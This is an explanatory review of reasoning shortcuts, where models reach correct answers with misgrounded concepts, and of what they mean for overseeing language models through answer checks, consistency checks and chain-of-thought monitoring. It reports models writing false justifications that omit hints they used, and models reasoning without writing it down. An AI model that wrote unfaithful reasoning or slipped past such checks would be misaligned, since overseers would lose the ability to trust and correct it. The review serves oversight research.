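# Reasoning shortcuts and the oversight of advanced AI: when coherent, correct-looking reasoning uses concepts that mean the wrong thing

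## The argument and the ideas it rests on

A machine-learning model has a reasoning shortcut when it gives right answers and obeys every rule its designers wrote down, but the concepts it reasons with mean the wrong thing. The standard example is a self-driving car whose rule is to stop whenever it detects a pedestrian or a red light. A pedestrian steps into the road and the car stops, but it reports "red light" as the reason when there is no red light. Because the car took the right action and followed its rule, someone who looked only at the driving record would never discover the error.

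The example comes from neuro-symbolic AI, a branch of machine learning that joins neural networks to logical rules. Marconato, Bortolotti and colleagues (2026) build their survey of reasoning shortcuts, *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, around this example. It matters outside that branch because the people and systems that oversee large language models, the models behind today's chatbots, often check the same things the car gets right: whether the answer is correct, whether the steps follow, and whether the outputs agree with one another. A language model might then pass every check even if its concepts mean the wrong things. This is still an unproven concern. Marconato and colleagues list the link to such models as an open question and expect that their theory will need extending before it can cover them.

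### Concepts, and the training that shapes them

Here, a concept is an intermediate property, such as "pedestrian present", that a model works out on the way to its answer. A concept's grounding is the link between its name and the things in the world that make the model apply it. A concept is misgrounded when the model applies it to something other than what its name means. The car's "red light" concept is misgrounded because pedestrians also trigger it.

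The car's software is a neuro-symbolic predictor, which has two parts. A neural network takes in a dashcam image and gives a probability for each concept. In the survey's worked example, the probabilities are 0.9 for a red light, 0.2 for a pedestrian and 0.1 for a green light. A layer of logic then applies the rule to those values and outputs "stop". The designers write the rule by hand, and the network learns the concepts from examples. Those examples usually contain only images and correct actions, because paying people to mark every light and pedestrian is expensive. With no labels for red lights, the network learns whatever meaning of "red light" produces the correct actions, and only the name comes from the rule.

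A model can give correct answers using concepts that mean the wrong thing, and this is easy to miss. In an ordinary logic program, a symbol called "red_light" means what the programmer intends, and Marconato and colleagues think that people expect the same of models that learn their symbols. The mistake becomes visible when someone reuses the concept. If a network that labels pedestrians as red lights is put in an ambulance whose rules let it cross red lights in an emergency, the ambulance will drive on when there are people in the road.

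An overseer has to judge a language model's reasoning from its text, because the model has no separate layer of logic to inspect. The most relevant text is the chain of thought, which the model writes before its final answer. In training, outcome supervision rewards only the final answer, while process supervision also grades the individual steps. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared the two on grade-school arithmetic. For the step grades, annotators saw the problem, a reference solution and the model's solution, and marked the first step with a major mistake. Every step before that one counted as correct, and that step and all later ones counted as incorrect.

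In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) credit outcome supervision with raising language models from poor to near-maximum scores in mathematics competitions such as AIME within a year. But they add that "correct answers don't guarantee correct reasoning".

Both methods need a person or a file to supply the correct answer. Label-free consistency training instead rewards a model's outputs for agreeing with one another. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, 2026) studies a simple version that rewards answers matching the model's own majority vote. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) introduced a more elaborate version called Internal Coherence Maximization. This algorithm searches for a set of true-or-false labels that the model can easily predict from one another and that break no simple logical rule, such as the rule that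 two different answers to one question cannot both be true. It then fine-tunes the model on those labels.

### Why overseers look for coherence

People train or judge a model by its agreement with itself mostly because they cannot check its work directly. According to *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), human supervision can fall short because an AI agent may act faster than a person can review its work, or may work outside the reviewer's expertise. Researchers call this problem scalable oversight. Some proposals aim to extend human judgement, such as debate, in which models argue about an answer in front of a weaker judge. But *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes an earlier comparison across four games in which every oversight method succeeded less often as the overseen system grew stronger.

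Coherence is attractive for oversight because a person can check it without knowing the answer. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, give the example of a forecasting model that puts Argentina's chance of winning the 2026 World Cup at 50%. The model must then give Argentina at least a 50% chance of getting through the group stage. If it doesn't, at least one of the two forecasts is wrong, though the check doesn't show which.

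Such checks find mistakes even in systems far better than any human. Fluri and colleagues tested Leela Chess Zero, a superhuman chess engine, on positions where rotating or mirroring the board changes nothing about the game. The engine was consistent most of the time, but in some positions its estimate of the winning chances changed by as much as 69%, which even a beginner can see is an error.

The check can prove that a forecaster made a mistake, but passing it is only weak evidence that the forecasts are accurate. A forecaster that gave Argentina a 50% chance of winning the cup and a 60% chance of getting out of the group stage would pass, even if both numbers were badly wrong.

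Training a model for consistency, rather than only testing for it, can widen the gap between consistency and correctness. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, learning from its own majority answers on a set of hard competition problems. Almost all of those answers were wrong. As training went on, nearly all of the model's samples came to agree, and its accuracy fell to zero.

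That is close to a worst case, because the model started with almost nothing right. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) argues that majority-vote rewards often push a model in much the same direction as verified answers would. Training adds up the signal from many problems, and errors that differ from problem to problem largely cancel. Randomly flipping up to 30% of the correct labels did not change the direction of the update. Rewards that favoured the same kind of response on every problem, such as confident answers, did measurably worse. A misgrounded concept seems closer to these rewards, since it would cause the same kind of error wherever it came up, though this is an inference that the experiment did not test.

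### The argument in four steps

Put together, the case for worrying runs as follows.

1. Rules and correct answers together can leave open what a model's concepts mean.
2. Where they do, training has no reason to prefer the intended meaning to another one that fits equally well.
3. Several methods of overseeing advanced models check only rules, answers or consistency.
4. So passing those checks does not show that a model's concepts mean what they say.

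Step 1 has been proved for neuro-symbolic predictors. Suppose a model must learn to read handwritten digits from two sums, 2 + 3 = 5 and 4 + 5 = 9, in which the digits being added are images. A model that reads every digit correctly fits this data, but so does one that reads the 2 as a 4, the 3 as a 1, the 4 as a 3 and the 5 as a 6, because 4 + 1 = 5 and 3 + 6 = 9. More examples would rule out this misreading, but they do not always help. Whenever the rule leads from two different sets of concept values to the same answer, a model can reach a perfect score without learning the intended concepts, even with unlimited, error-free data. The car is such a case, since "pedestrian" and "red light" both lead to "stop". *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces the ambiguity to such symmetries in the rules.

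The proof assumes that the true concepts determine the correct answer and that the network is flexible enough to learn any mapping from images to concepts. It establishes only that a shortcut is possible. Marconato and colleagues acknowledge that a model may still learn the intended meaning, but they cite many experiments in which models under ordinary training did not.

For the same predictors, training does not favour the intended meaning over another that gives identical answers, because a reward for answers cannot separate the two. *Neuro-Symbolic Continual Learning* (2023) states more generally that shortcuts are a risk as long as training optimises a quantity that neither measures concept quality nor correlates with it.

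That condition may not hold for language models, because they have read an enormous amount of human text before any later training and may already have learned the intended concept from it. Wen and colleagues rely on the claim that pretrained models already represent concepts such as truthfulness and mathematical correctness, so that training only has to draw them out. Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, offer a theory of why this can work. They propose that the pretrained model itself supplies the missing supervision, and that a search for coherence succeeds when that model is a good approximation to whatever process generated the correct answers. Even Marconato and colleagues expect pretraining to partly replace concept labels, at least for simple properties like colour and shape.

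So for language models step 2 is an empirical claim, and it may be true for some concepts and false for others. Pretraining makes a model more likely to use some of the meanings that fit than others. Whether the most likely meaning is the one the overseer had in mind probably depends on how ordinary the concept is.

The word "only" makes step 3 weak, because an annotator who understands arithmetic and grades a solution line by line is checking more than coherence. It is also unclear how much the more ambitious methods are used outside research. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) finds no documented case of a frontier AI company using scalable oversight protocols in production. Rewards for final answers, by contrast, are a central part of current training. We have to examine each method to find out what it checks and what else its users check alongside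 it. The cases in the following sections test steps 2 and 3 in this way.

If both hold for some method, step 4 follows for that method. The passing grade was then no evidence that the concepts are right, though they may still be.

### Three faults that look alike

Reasoning can be faulty in several ways even when the answer is correct, and much of the evidence about language models concerns faults other than misgrounding. In a simple example problem, three boxes hold 12 pencils each, someone gives away 6 pencils, and the solver must find how many are left.

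A model makes **an invalid step** when it writes "3 × 12 = 38, and 38 − 6 = 30". The answer, 30, is correct because the two errors cancel, but anyone who can do the arithmetic can find them by reading the solution. Uesato and colleagues call this trace error and measure it among solutions with correct final answers, where checking only the answer would miss it. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) reports several recurring patterns of trace error in newer models.

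**Unfaithful reasoning.** *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) calls reasoning faithful when the text accurately represents the process behind the model's prediction. Suppose a model has met a problem before and recalls that the answer is 30, then writes "3 × 12 = 36, and 36 − 6 = 30". The arithmetic is correct, but the reasoning is unfaithful because the model didn't use it to reach the answer. Closer reading will not reveal this, so somebody has to experiment on the model, for instance by changing a line of the text to see whether the answer changes. The problem has some urgency because a large group of researchers regards reading chains of thought as a new but fragile opportunity for AI safety (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, 2025).

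The car's reasoning can be written as "there is a red light; a red light means stop; therefore stop". The conclusion follows, and the text is faithful, since the network's value for "red light" did produce the stop. But the term "red light" is misgrounded, because the network also applies it to pedestrians. Making the car's explanations more faithful would not fix this, because they already report the computation accurately.

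The last fault, misgrounding, shows up as an ordinary false step when a grader can compare each statement with the world. A passenger looking through the windscreen would say that the first line is false, and the instructions that Uesato and colleagues gave their annotators counted a step as a major mistake if "the information expressed is incorrect". Misgrounding stays hidden when the grader checks only whether each line follows from the one before. It also stays hidden when the right and wrong meanings agree on every case the grader sees. For example, a language model that grades proofs might apply "rigorous" to whatever is laid out like a textbook. If the tidy proofs in the test set are also the sound ones, checking its verdicts would reveal no errors. Finally, misgrounding stays hidden when the grader cannot tell whether a statement is true, which is the position of anyone overseeing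 a system more capable than themselves.

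## Pretrained models that supply the symbols

The best reason to doubt that the neuro-symbolic result carries over to advanced models is that pretraining may already have taught them the intended concepts. A foundation model, meaning a large model trained on a broad range of text or images, has been trained on many descriptions of traffic lights and pedestrians before anyone gives it a rule to follow. If this training fixes what its concepts mean, an ambiguous rule does little harm.

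### Why pretraining might settle the meanings

Two known remedies for reasoning shortcuts are to label the concepts directly and to train the model on several tasks that share them. Pretraining may do some of both without anyone planning it, which supports the optimistic view. Marconato and colleagues reason that a model that must match a huge number of images to their captions probably has to keep colours and shapes apart.

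A few labelled examples can greatly improve how accurately a model recognises concepts. *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (Galván-López, Upreti and colleagues, 2026) uses pairs of handwritten digits for which the training data gives only the sum. A sum of 10 fits nine different pairs of non-zero digits. An earlier method that searched among the fitting pairs without any labelled images identified 27% of the digits correctly. The new method, which had one labelled image of each digit to compare against, identified 96%. Captioned images from the web supply far more than one example per concept, though digits are an easy case because each one looks distinctive. In results collected by Marconato and colleagues, concept labels prevented every shortcut on arithmetic and on simple drawn scenes, but not on real driving images.

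Extra tasks also help by ruling out remappings, which are functions from the true concept values to the values the model assigns. In the earlier example, 2 + 3 = 5 and 4 + 5 = 9, suppose the model can map each of the four digits to any number from 0 to 9. Sixty remappings give both sums correctly, and only one of them is intended. If the model must also output whether the first digit in each sum is larger than the second, 15 remain. If it must output the sums and the products, without the comparison, four remain, because swapping the 2 with the 3, or the 4 with the 5, changes neither the sum nor the product. (Marconato and colleagues use the same example and state that sum and product together leave only the intended remapping, but they overlook these swaps.) All three tasks together leave only the intended remapping.

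Predicting human text could work like a large collection of such tasks. A model that mixed up pedestrians and red lights would predict badly wherever a text treated them differently, as nearly every text about either one does. But there is no obvious way to count the remappings that ordinary text rules out, and in the digit example the choice of task mattered a great deal. It is therefore worth looking at what happens when researchers let a pretrained model supply the concepts.

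### Prompting a model for the symbols

The most direct way to get symbols from a pretrained model is to prompt it for them. In *The Road to Generalizable Neuro-Symbolic Learning Should be Paved with Foundation Models*, Stein, Velingker and colleagues (2025) replaced the network that learns the concepts in neuro-symbolic systems with a foundation model. They prompt the model with a description of the symbol they want, a few examples and a fixed set of possible answers. An ordinary program then computes the result. To add five handwritten digits, for example, the model looks at one image at a time and outputs a number from 0 to 9, and the program adds the numbers. No part of the system learns from whether the final answer was right.

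They compared it with two conventional systems, Scallop and ISED, which train their networks through the program using only the final answers. For each task, the table gives the accuracy of the better of these two systems and of the best prompted model.

| Task | Symbols the program uses | Best trained system | Best prompted model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add five handwritten digits | Digits | 97.5% | 86.0% |
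| Evaluate a handwritten formula | Digits and operators | 96.6% | 71.0% |
| Work out a family relationship from a story | Relationships in the story | 40.0% | 79.0% |
| Answer a question about a scene of objects | Properties of the objects | 75.0% | 90.0% |
| Name a plant from a photograph of a leaf | Edge, shape and texture | 82.3% | 50.9% |

Larger models did better on most of these tasks. In the Qwen2.5-VL family, increasing the size from 3 billion to 72 billion parameters raised accuracy from 7.5% to 79% on the digit sums and from 25% to 90% on the scenes, but only from 21.5% to 39% on the leaves. The strongest models tested, such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, are now old, and current ones would probably score higher.

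The trained systems do better on final answers in three of the five tasks. Stein and colleagues checked how often Scallop had found the true symbols in the problems that it got right and a prompted Gemini got wrong. It had found them in 14% of cases on the scenes, 16% on the leaves, and none on the family stories. They call this fault symbol hallucination. The network outputs symbols that do not seem to be in the input, and the program turns them into the correct answer.

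A companion paper, *Neuro-Symbolic Programming in the Age of Foundation Models* (Stein, Naik and colleagues, 2025), prints one of the stories. Benjamin is the uncle of Timothy. Timothy takes his son William out for pizza, and William has two daughters, Christina and Connie. The question is how Benjamin is related to Connie. He is her great-great-uncle, but the task's list of permitted relationships has no term for that. Gemini extracted every relationship correctly, and the program returned "unknown". Scallop extracted "Benjamin is son of Timothy", which contradicts the story. That error would make Benjamin William's brother and therefore Connie's uncle, and the benchmark counts "uncle" as correct.

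The car in the driving example could have stopped for the right reason, but in the family story the program couldn't derive the expected answer from the correct symbols, so the network had to get a symbol wrong to produce that answer. Stein and colleagues use their term for both situations. The second may be more common in practice, because handwritten rules are often incomplete.

With the leaves, the true symbols may also not be visible at all. The program identifies a plant using a decision tree from a plant database, based on features such as whether the leaf's edge is smooth or finely toothed. Ten people recruited online looked at 45 readings on which Scallop and Gemini disagreed. They judged Scallop wrong on 59% of the edges and 60% of the shapes, even though all of its final answers were correct. On texture, they agreed with one another barely more than chance would predict, so the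 photographs probably don't show it well enough for anyone to tell.

In these experiments, the trained model was the one that hallucinated. Training through the program had rewarded Scallop for any symbol that led to the expected answer. The prompted model was not rewarded this way, so its mistakes were not especially likely to cancel out. When it misread a symbol that mattered, its answer would usually be wrong too, and an overseer who checked answers could notice. This is good evidence for the optimistic view, but Stein and colleagues measured symbols only on problems that Scallop won, so their results don't show how often the prompted model's own correct answers rested on misread symbols.

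Their result also depends on not fine-tuning the pretrained model. They accept that fine-tuning a foundation model inside such a system would reintroduce the risk of the same faults. They expect a capable starting model to limit the damage, but they did not test this. This is a large gap for oversight, because developers keep training advanced language models after pretraining, and rewarding a model for correct final answers resembles Scallop's training more than it resembles prompting.

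### Concept labels from a vision-language model

Another way to use a pretrained model is to have it label the concepts and then train a smaller model on the labels. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2025) tests this on concept bottleneck models, which are image classifiers that first score a list of named concepts, such as "black wing", and then compute the answer as a weighted sum of the scores. People can inspect the scores to see why the model gave its answer, provided the scores measure the concepts they are named after. Human labels normally ensure this, but they are expensive, so several recent designs take the labels from vision-language models, which train on images and text together.

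The quality of the labels varied widely with the type of image. On photographs of birds, 97% of the concepts that the model Grounding DINO marked as present were there, and it found 90% of the concepts that were there to find. On the same two measures, the best labeller scored 69% and 67% on celebrity faces. On computer-generated scenes of simple shapes, the best labeller, CLIP, scored 32% and 30%.

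That last result is surprising because the concepts, such as "red floor" and "cube shaped object", are ones that pretraining should teach. Debole and colleagues suspect that the labellers had learned these concepts, but that the artificial images looked too different from the photographs in the training data. If they are right, a model can learn a concept well and still misapply it when the input is unfamiliar.

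They then compared classifiers trained on human labels with classifiers trained on machine labels. The next table shows one of the machine-labelled designs, which uses CLIP. The task score is 1 when every answer is right. The concept score is roughly the chance that the model scores an image containing a concept above an image without it, averaged over all concepts.

| Task | Human labels: task score | Human labels: concept score | CLIP labels: task score | CLIP labels: concept score |
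|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find a red pill among simple shapes | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.31 |
| Classify celebrities as male or female | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.41 |
| Identify the species of a bird | 0.69 | 0.91 | 0.68 | 0.25 |

The task scores are nearly the same, with the machine-labelled model slightly ahead on faces, but its concepts are far worse on every task. The exact concept scores may be unreliable. Random guessing should get about 0.5, and poor labels, which Debole and colleagues suggest as the cause, do not obviously explain why a model would do worse than that. The contrast between the human and machine labels seems more reliable. Better labels did help. On the birds, a classifier that used Grounding DINO's labels reached a concept score of 0.79.

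The answers can be right even when the concepts are this bad, for two reasons. First, no fixed rule connects the concepts to the answer. The classifier learns the weights in its final sum, so it can use a concept score whatever the score tracks. The second reason is leakage, in which a concept score carries extra information about the answer. Debole and colleagues illustrate leakage with a face classifier whose "young" score also responds to the name of a basketball team in the picture, because the name helps to predict "male".

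To measure leakage, they took the concepts least related to the answer and tried to predict the answer from the model's scores for them, then from their true values. If the scores predicted the answer better than the true values did, the scores had leaked information about the answer. They repeated this with more and more concepts and combined the results into a measure that runs from 0 to 1. On the faces, the classifier trained on human labels already leaked a good deal, at 0.41. One that used labels from LLaVA, a small vision-language model, reached 0.99. The prompt for LLaVA may be partly to blame, since it named the class of each image before asking about the concepts. Saying that a picture showed a man, for example, may have made LLaVA more likely to report a moustache.

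The fault in these classifiers differs slightly from the car's. The driving network learned the wrong concept because that concept led to correct actions. In the CLIP design, the part that scores concepts learns only from CLIP's labels, not from the answers, so the errors come from the labeller and the final sum only compensates for them. Marconato and colleagues use a broader term, joint reasoning shortcut, for cases in which a model learns its rules as well as its concepts and gets correct answers from a wrong concept, a wrong rule or both. There can be many more of these than of ordinary reasoning shortcuts, and labelling the concepts does not necessarily lead the model to the right rule. Language models also learn their own rules, so joint reasoning shortcuts are probably the closer match to them, if the comparison holds at all.

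Debole and colleagues used small or old labellers because such designs normally use them, and they left larger ones for later work. Today's models would surely label the simple shapes better, which would improve the concepts. But the task score would be no better a guide to the concepts, because a learned final sum can hide bad labels, wherever they come from.

Some designs also let a language model choose which concepts to use, which adds another source of error. Debole and colleagues avoided this by using the human list. They found that earlier systems had used concepts such as "a Mohs hardness of 10" and "a trackpad or mouse" to identify birds.

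Newer systems try to tie the symbols more closely to the images. Sinha, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Concept-RuleNet*, criticise existing methods because they derive symbols only from class names. Their system first collects visual concepts from a sample of the training images, and later uses a separate model to check how strongly each symbol is present in a new image. *Synthesizing Visual Concepts as Vision-Language Programs* (2025) has a vision-language model supply the symbols and then searches for a short program that sorts a handful of example images correctly. It reports clear gains in accuracy on new images. Better symbols would produce such gains, but Debole's classifiers show that a system can be highly accurate without them.

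### What remains open

Marconato and colleagues take a position between the two views. They think foundation models plausibly produce high-quality concepts in some domains, but they urge caution, citing Debole and colleagues and reports that such models hallucinate and are not always logically consistent. They also describe symbol hallucinations as the counterpart of reasoning shortcuts in prompted models, with a different cause because no fixed rule creates the ambiguity. This does not match what Stein and colleagues reported, since their hallucinating system was Scallop, which did train through a fixed program. Prompted models may well have this fault, but Stein and colleagues did not demonstrate it.

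Marconato and colleagues also leave open whether foundation models have reasoning shortcuts in the strict sense, since their theory relies on a separate list of concepts and a known rule, and a language model has neither. Researchers who study language models already use the term "reasoning shortcut", but with another meaning. Suppose someone asks a model in which city of the Orange Free State the author of *The Lord of the Rings* was born. The model should identify Tolkien and then recall his birthplace, but it may answer "Bloemfontein" simply because the question mentions the Orange Free State. The concepts could all be correct here, but the model has skipped a step. Marconato and colleagues think this might count as a joint reasoning shortcut with correct concepts and a wrong rule, though nobody has worked out the connection.

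In the worst case, even genuine concept labels must cover every combination of concepts to rule out every shortcut, because a flexible network can fit all the combinations it has seen and get the rest wrong. Pretraining may have the same limit, since web images and text include many examples of common combinations but few of strange ones. They also label some concepts much more reliably than others. A caption with the word "red" nearly always describes something red, but a writer may call an argument "rigorous" just to praise it. This suggests, by inference from the neuro-symbolic theory, that pretraining will help most with the concepts that overseers least need to worry about.

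### The same dispute in philosophy

Philosophers of language argued about a more general version of this problem in the 1980s. Hilary Putnam used a thought experiment to argue that even a complete list of true sentences would not settle what the words in them refer to. If we match each object in the world with another and reinterpret every word accordingly, "cat" might refer to cherries and "mat" to trees. "Is on" would then hold between a cherry and a tree exactly when the matching cat is on the matching mat. "The cat is on the mat" would be true under the new reading whenever it was true under the old one, and the same goes for every other sentence. Adding that "cat" refers to whatever causes people to say "cat" does not help, because "causes" and "refers" are reinterpreted too.

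David Lewis replied that the candidates are not equally good. He argued that cats form a more natural group than a shuffled collection of objects, and that a word refers to the most natural thing that fits how people use it. For Lewis, this was a fact about what makes an interpretation correct, whether or not anyone has stated it, rather than one more sentence that Putnam could reinterpret.

Putnam's argument suggests that adding constraints will never be enough if the constraints are only more sentences. But his shuffle changes the meaning of every word at once, which cannot happen in a neuro-symbolic predictor, because its program still adds when it should and a 9 in the training data is still a 9. That is why a third task could eliminate the last wrong readings of the digits. More constraints can fix a concept's meaning when they connect it to something a remapping cannot change, such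 as a known answer or a labelled image. They cannot distinguish two concepts if swapping the two leaves every constraint satisfied.

When several meanings still fit, Lewis's reply shifts attention to the learner's built-in preferences. Lewis thought of naturalness as a feature of the world, the same for everyone. But a model's preferences come from its design and pretraining, and the concepts most salient to it may not be the ones its human overseer finds natural. The model and the overseer almost certainly agree about traffic lights, but they might not agree in the case of the proof grader described earlier, because the layout of a textbook could be easier for the model to recognise than a sound argument.

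## Chains of thought rewarded only for the right answer

Reasoning models write a long chain of thought before they answer. Developers now train them with outcome supervision, the kind of training that gave Scallop and the driving network their faulty concepts. In the usual method, the model makes several attempts at a problem, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely, including their chains of thought, which nobody has graded. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Semantics* that training therefore reinforces a faulty chain of thought that happens to end in the right answer just as much as a sound one.

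So the words in a chain of thought could, in principle, come to mean the wrong thing, as the car's "red light" did. How likely this is depends on how closely the two systems match.

### Matching the parts

| Part | Driving car | Reasoning language model |
|---|---|---|
| Input | A dashcam image | The text of a problem |
| Concepts | Values for "red light", "pedestrian" and so on | Words and intermediate results in the chain of thought |
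| Rule | "Stop for a pedestrian or a red light" | Whatever the model does to get from the problem and its own text to an answer |
| Label | The correct action | The correct final answer |
| Fixed | The rule and the names of the concepts | Only the check on the final answer |
| Learned | When to apply each concept | What to write, and how to use it |

A little notation makes the differences clearer. Let x be the input, c a full set of concept values and y the answer. The car's probability of giving the answer y is

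p(y | x) = Σ_c p(c | x) × p(y | c)

For each possible set of concept values, this multiplies the probability that the network reads those values in the image by the probability that the rule leads from them to y, and then adds up the results. For a language model that writes a chain of thought t, the formula becomes

p(y | x) = Σ_t p(t | x) × p(y | x, t)

The car's designers fix p(y | c), so training can change only the network's readings. A language model learns both factors, and the second also depends on x because the model can still read the problem while it writes the answer. The reward compares y with the correct answer to x and does not include the chain of thought t.

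Without a fixed rule, the words are less constrained than the car's concepts. A fixed addition program treats every "4" as a 4, but a language model could learn to write "4" for a 2, treat that "4" as a 2 in later steps, and still answer every problem correctly. In Marconato and colleagues' terms, this would be a joint reasoning shortcut.

The car's image affects its action only through the concepts, but a language model may work out the answer directly from the problem and write a chain of thought that contributes nothing. That reasoning would be unfaithful, and there would be little point in asking whether its concepts were misgrounded, because the answer would not depend on them.

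In April 2025, researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave two models hints about the answers to test questions, according to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026). They examined the cases in which a hint changed the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. The researchers then rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that followed the hints. The models often wrote false arguments for those answers and didn't mention the hints.

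But a model can leave a hint out of its written reasoning and still use that reasoning to reach its answer. Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava showed in July 2026 that a hint can shape the written steps without appearing in them. For some models, more than half of the explanations judged unfaithful for not mentioning the hint were faithful by other measures.

Models can probably bypass their written reasoning more easily as they improve. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that models which predict text better after pretraining also reason better without writing anything down, and that some architecture changes also improve this unwritten reasoning.

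The last mismatch is more encouraging, because a language model's words already have meanings from pretraining. A reward for correct answers would have to change one of those meanings to give the model the same fault as the car.

### Mazes with checkable reasoning

A large model's chain of thought is hard to check for correctness because it may run to dozens of pages of ambiguous English. Valmeekam and colleagues avoided this problem by using a task in which a program can check every step.

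They trained small transformers, the type of neural network behind today's language models, to find a path through a maze on a 30 × 30 grid. Each training example contained a maze, a record of a search for the path, and the path itself. The search used A*, a standard algorithm that keeps a list of cells to explore and always picks the one with the lowest score. A cell's score is the number of steps taken to reach it from the start plus the number that would remain if there were no walls.

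The record, or trace, has a "create" line for each cell added to the list and a "close" line for each cell removed from it. For example, "create 3 5 c4 c7" means that the cell at position (3, 5) is 4 steps from the start and at least 7 from the goal. The checker replays the trace line by line and rejects it if any line breaks the algorithm's rules, for instance by exploring a wall, or if the trace leads to a different path from the one the model gives.

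The models had about 380 million parameters and started from random weights, so no symbol meant anything to them before training. Some trained on 500,000 mazes without loops, and others on 500,000 mazes with randomly placed walls. Valmeekam and colleagues also made a swapped version of each training set, in which every maze kept its correct path but had another maze's trace. The table gives results on new mazes of the training type and on cave-like mazes, a type none of the models had trained on. The figures for valid traces cover only the problems the model got right.

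| Training mazes | Training traces | Training type: correct paths | Training type: valid traces | Caves: correct paths | Caves: valid traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No loops | None | 10.0% | – | 0.1% | – |
| No loops | Correct | 79.9% | 97.7% | 0.0% | – |
| No loops | Swapped | 83.3% | 0.0% | 11.7% | 0.0% |
| Random walls | Correct | 56.2% | 81.1% | 62.1% | 85.2% |
| Random walls | Swapped | 89.1% | 0.0% | 95.4% | 0.0% |

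The swapped models never produced a valid trace, yet they found more correct paths than the models trained on correct traces. On the loop-free mazes they also did far better than a model trained without traces, so the traces helped even though they described the wrong maze. Valmeekam and colleagues repeated the random-wall experiment with different starting weights, and the swapped model again performed better.

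The results are less dramatic for the models that learned from correct traces. On loop-free mazes, nearly 98% of correct paths came with a valid trace, even though the checker rejects a trace for a single bad line. Validity fell on harder problems. In a separate test, a model trained on traces of 1,000 to 3,500 tokens (the units in which a model reads and writes) solved only 16% of the mazes that needed 4,000 to 4,500 tokens, and just 52% of those solutions had a valid trace. Some fall is unsurprising because a longer trace has more room for error, but nobody could have seen it from the correct paths alone.

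The next experiment is the closest to how developers train reasoning models. Valmeekam and colleagues trained the finished models further with a reward for correct paths. The loop-free model improved from 80% to 90% on its own type of maze, and 97–98% of its correct answers still had valid traces. The random-wall model improved from 56% to 89%, but the share of its correct answers with valid traces fell from 81% to 43%. Its correct paths with a valid trace fell from about 46% to 39% of all mazes, while those with an invalid trace rose from about 11% to 50%, so the whole improvement came from answers whose reasoning the checker rejected.

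### What was wrong with the traces

The swapped models were trained on traces that each came from a randomly chosen maze. These traces carried no information about the maze to be solved, so the models had to find the path from the maze itself and did not have the car's fault. Their traces are an extreme case of unfaithful reasoning.

It is unclear why such traces help. As Valmeekam and colleagues swapped a larger share of the traces, accuracy first fell and then rose again, which led them to think that consistency matters more than correct content. They speculate that intermediate tokens work like additions to the prompt that make a correct answer more likely, whether or not a person can understand them. The swapped traces may also have taught the models how mazes work in general, since each one was a correct search of some maze.

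The invalid traces from the other models are harder to classify. Sometimes the answer did not follow from the text. Across five types of maze, about 8% of the loop-free model's outputs contained a trace that followed the algorithm, and then a path that did not match the trace. In other cases, the tokens may have been useful in ways the checker could not detect, because it interprets "close" by its meaning in A*, which may not be how the model uses it.

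*State over Tokens* (2025) distinguishes between the state that a model's intermediate tokens carry from one step of a computation to the next and what those tokens mean when read as English. The two need not agree. *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables* (2025) offers some evidence for this view. Removing everything except numbers and symbols from the chains of thought had little effect on performance. On five-digit multiplication, models even did better when special tokens with no ordinary meaning replaced the written numbers, but they did worse on another kind of problem, which had larger numbers.

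Tokens like these are closer to the car's "red light", because they contribute to the answer but have a meaning that a reader would not guess. However, the researchers introduced them on purpose, so the experiment shows that a model can use such a code but doesn't show that a reward for correct answers would create one.

Pretraining could make a code less likely. Valmeekam and colleagues ran a smaller test on a pretrained model, Qwen3-8B, which they fine-tuned on 50,000 loop-free mazes with the traces written as English sentences. The table gives the percentage of correct paths.

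| Training traces | Training type | Loop-free with long corridors | Caves |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.7% | 78.2% | 61.5% |
| Correct | 100.0% | 99.3% | 53.4% |
| Swapped | 98.0% | 76.6% | 38.1% |

They take this as preliminary support for their main finding, since the model solved only 1.3% of the training type before fine-tuning. But the fairer comparison is with the model that learned from paths alone, and the swapped traces gave no advantage over that. Correct traces gave a large advantage on the long corridors, and every correct path there came with a valid trace. (On the caves, only about a third did.)

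The most surprising result, that irrelevant traces help, did not carry over to the pretrained model, where the content of the reasoning seems to have mattered more. That may be because the model had already learned what the words meant, but it was also about twenty times larger, and Valmeekam and colleagues note that it may have seen maze problems in pretraining.

### Changing the text and the words

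In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (March 2026), Hao, Chen and colleagues altered the chains of thought of three openly available models and measured the effect on their answers. They chose 50 requests for lists in which one item almost always appeared, such as Albert Einstein among the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. They then began the model's chain of thought with a sentence giving a reason to leave that item out, and let the model continue as though it had written the sentence itself.

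The expected item appeared in over 99% of the lists without the insertion and in between 7% and 44% with it, depending on the model and the reason. The inserted text affected the answers through its ordinary meaning, since the models responded to "avoid Einstein" much as an English speaker would. This counts against the idea that training on answers turns the whole chain of thought into a private code.

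The experiment is limited evidence about reasoning because the inserted sentence was closer to an instruction than to a step in an argument, and the questions had no correct answer that could counteract it. It also tested how a model reads a word, not when it would write one. Like the car, a language model could respond normally to a word but use it in the wrong situations.

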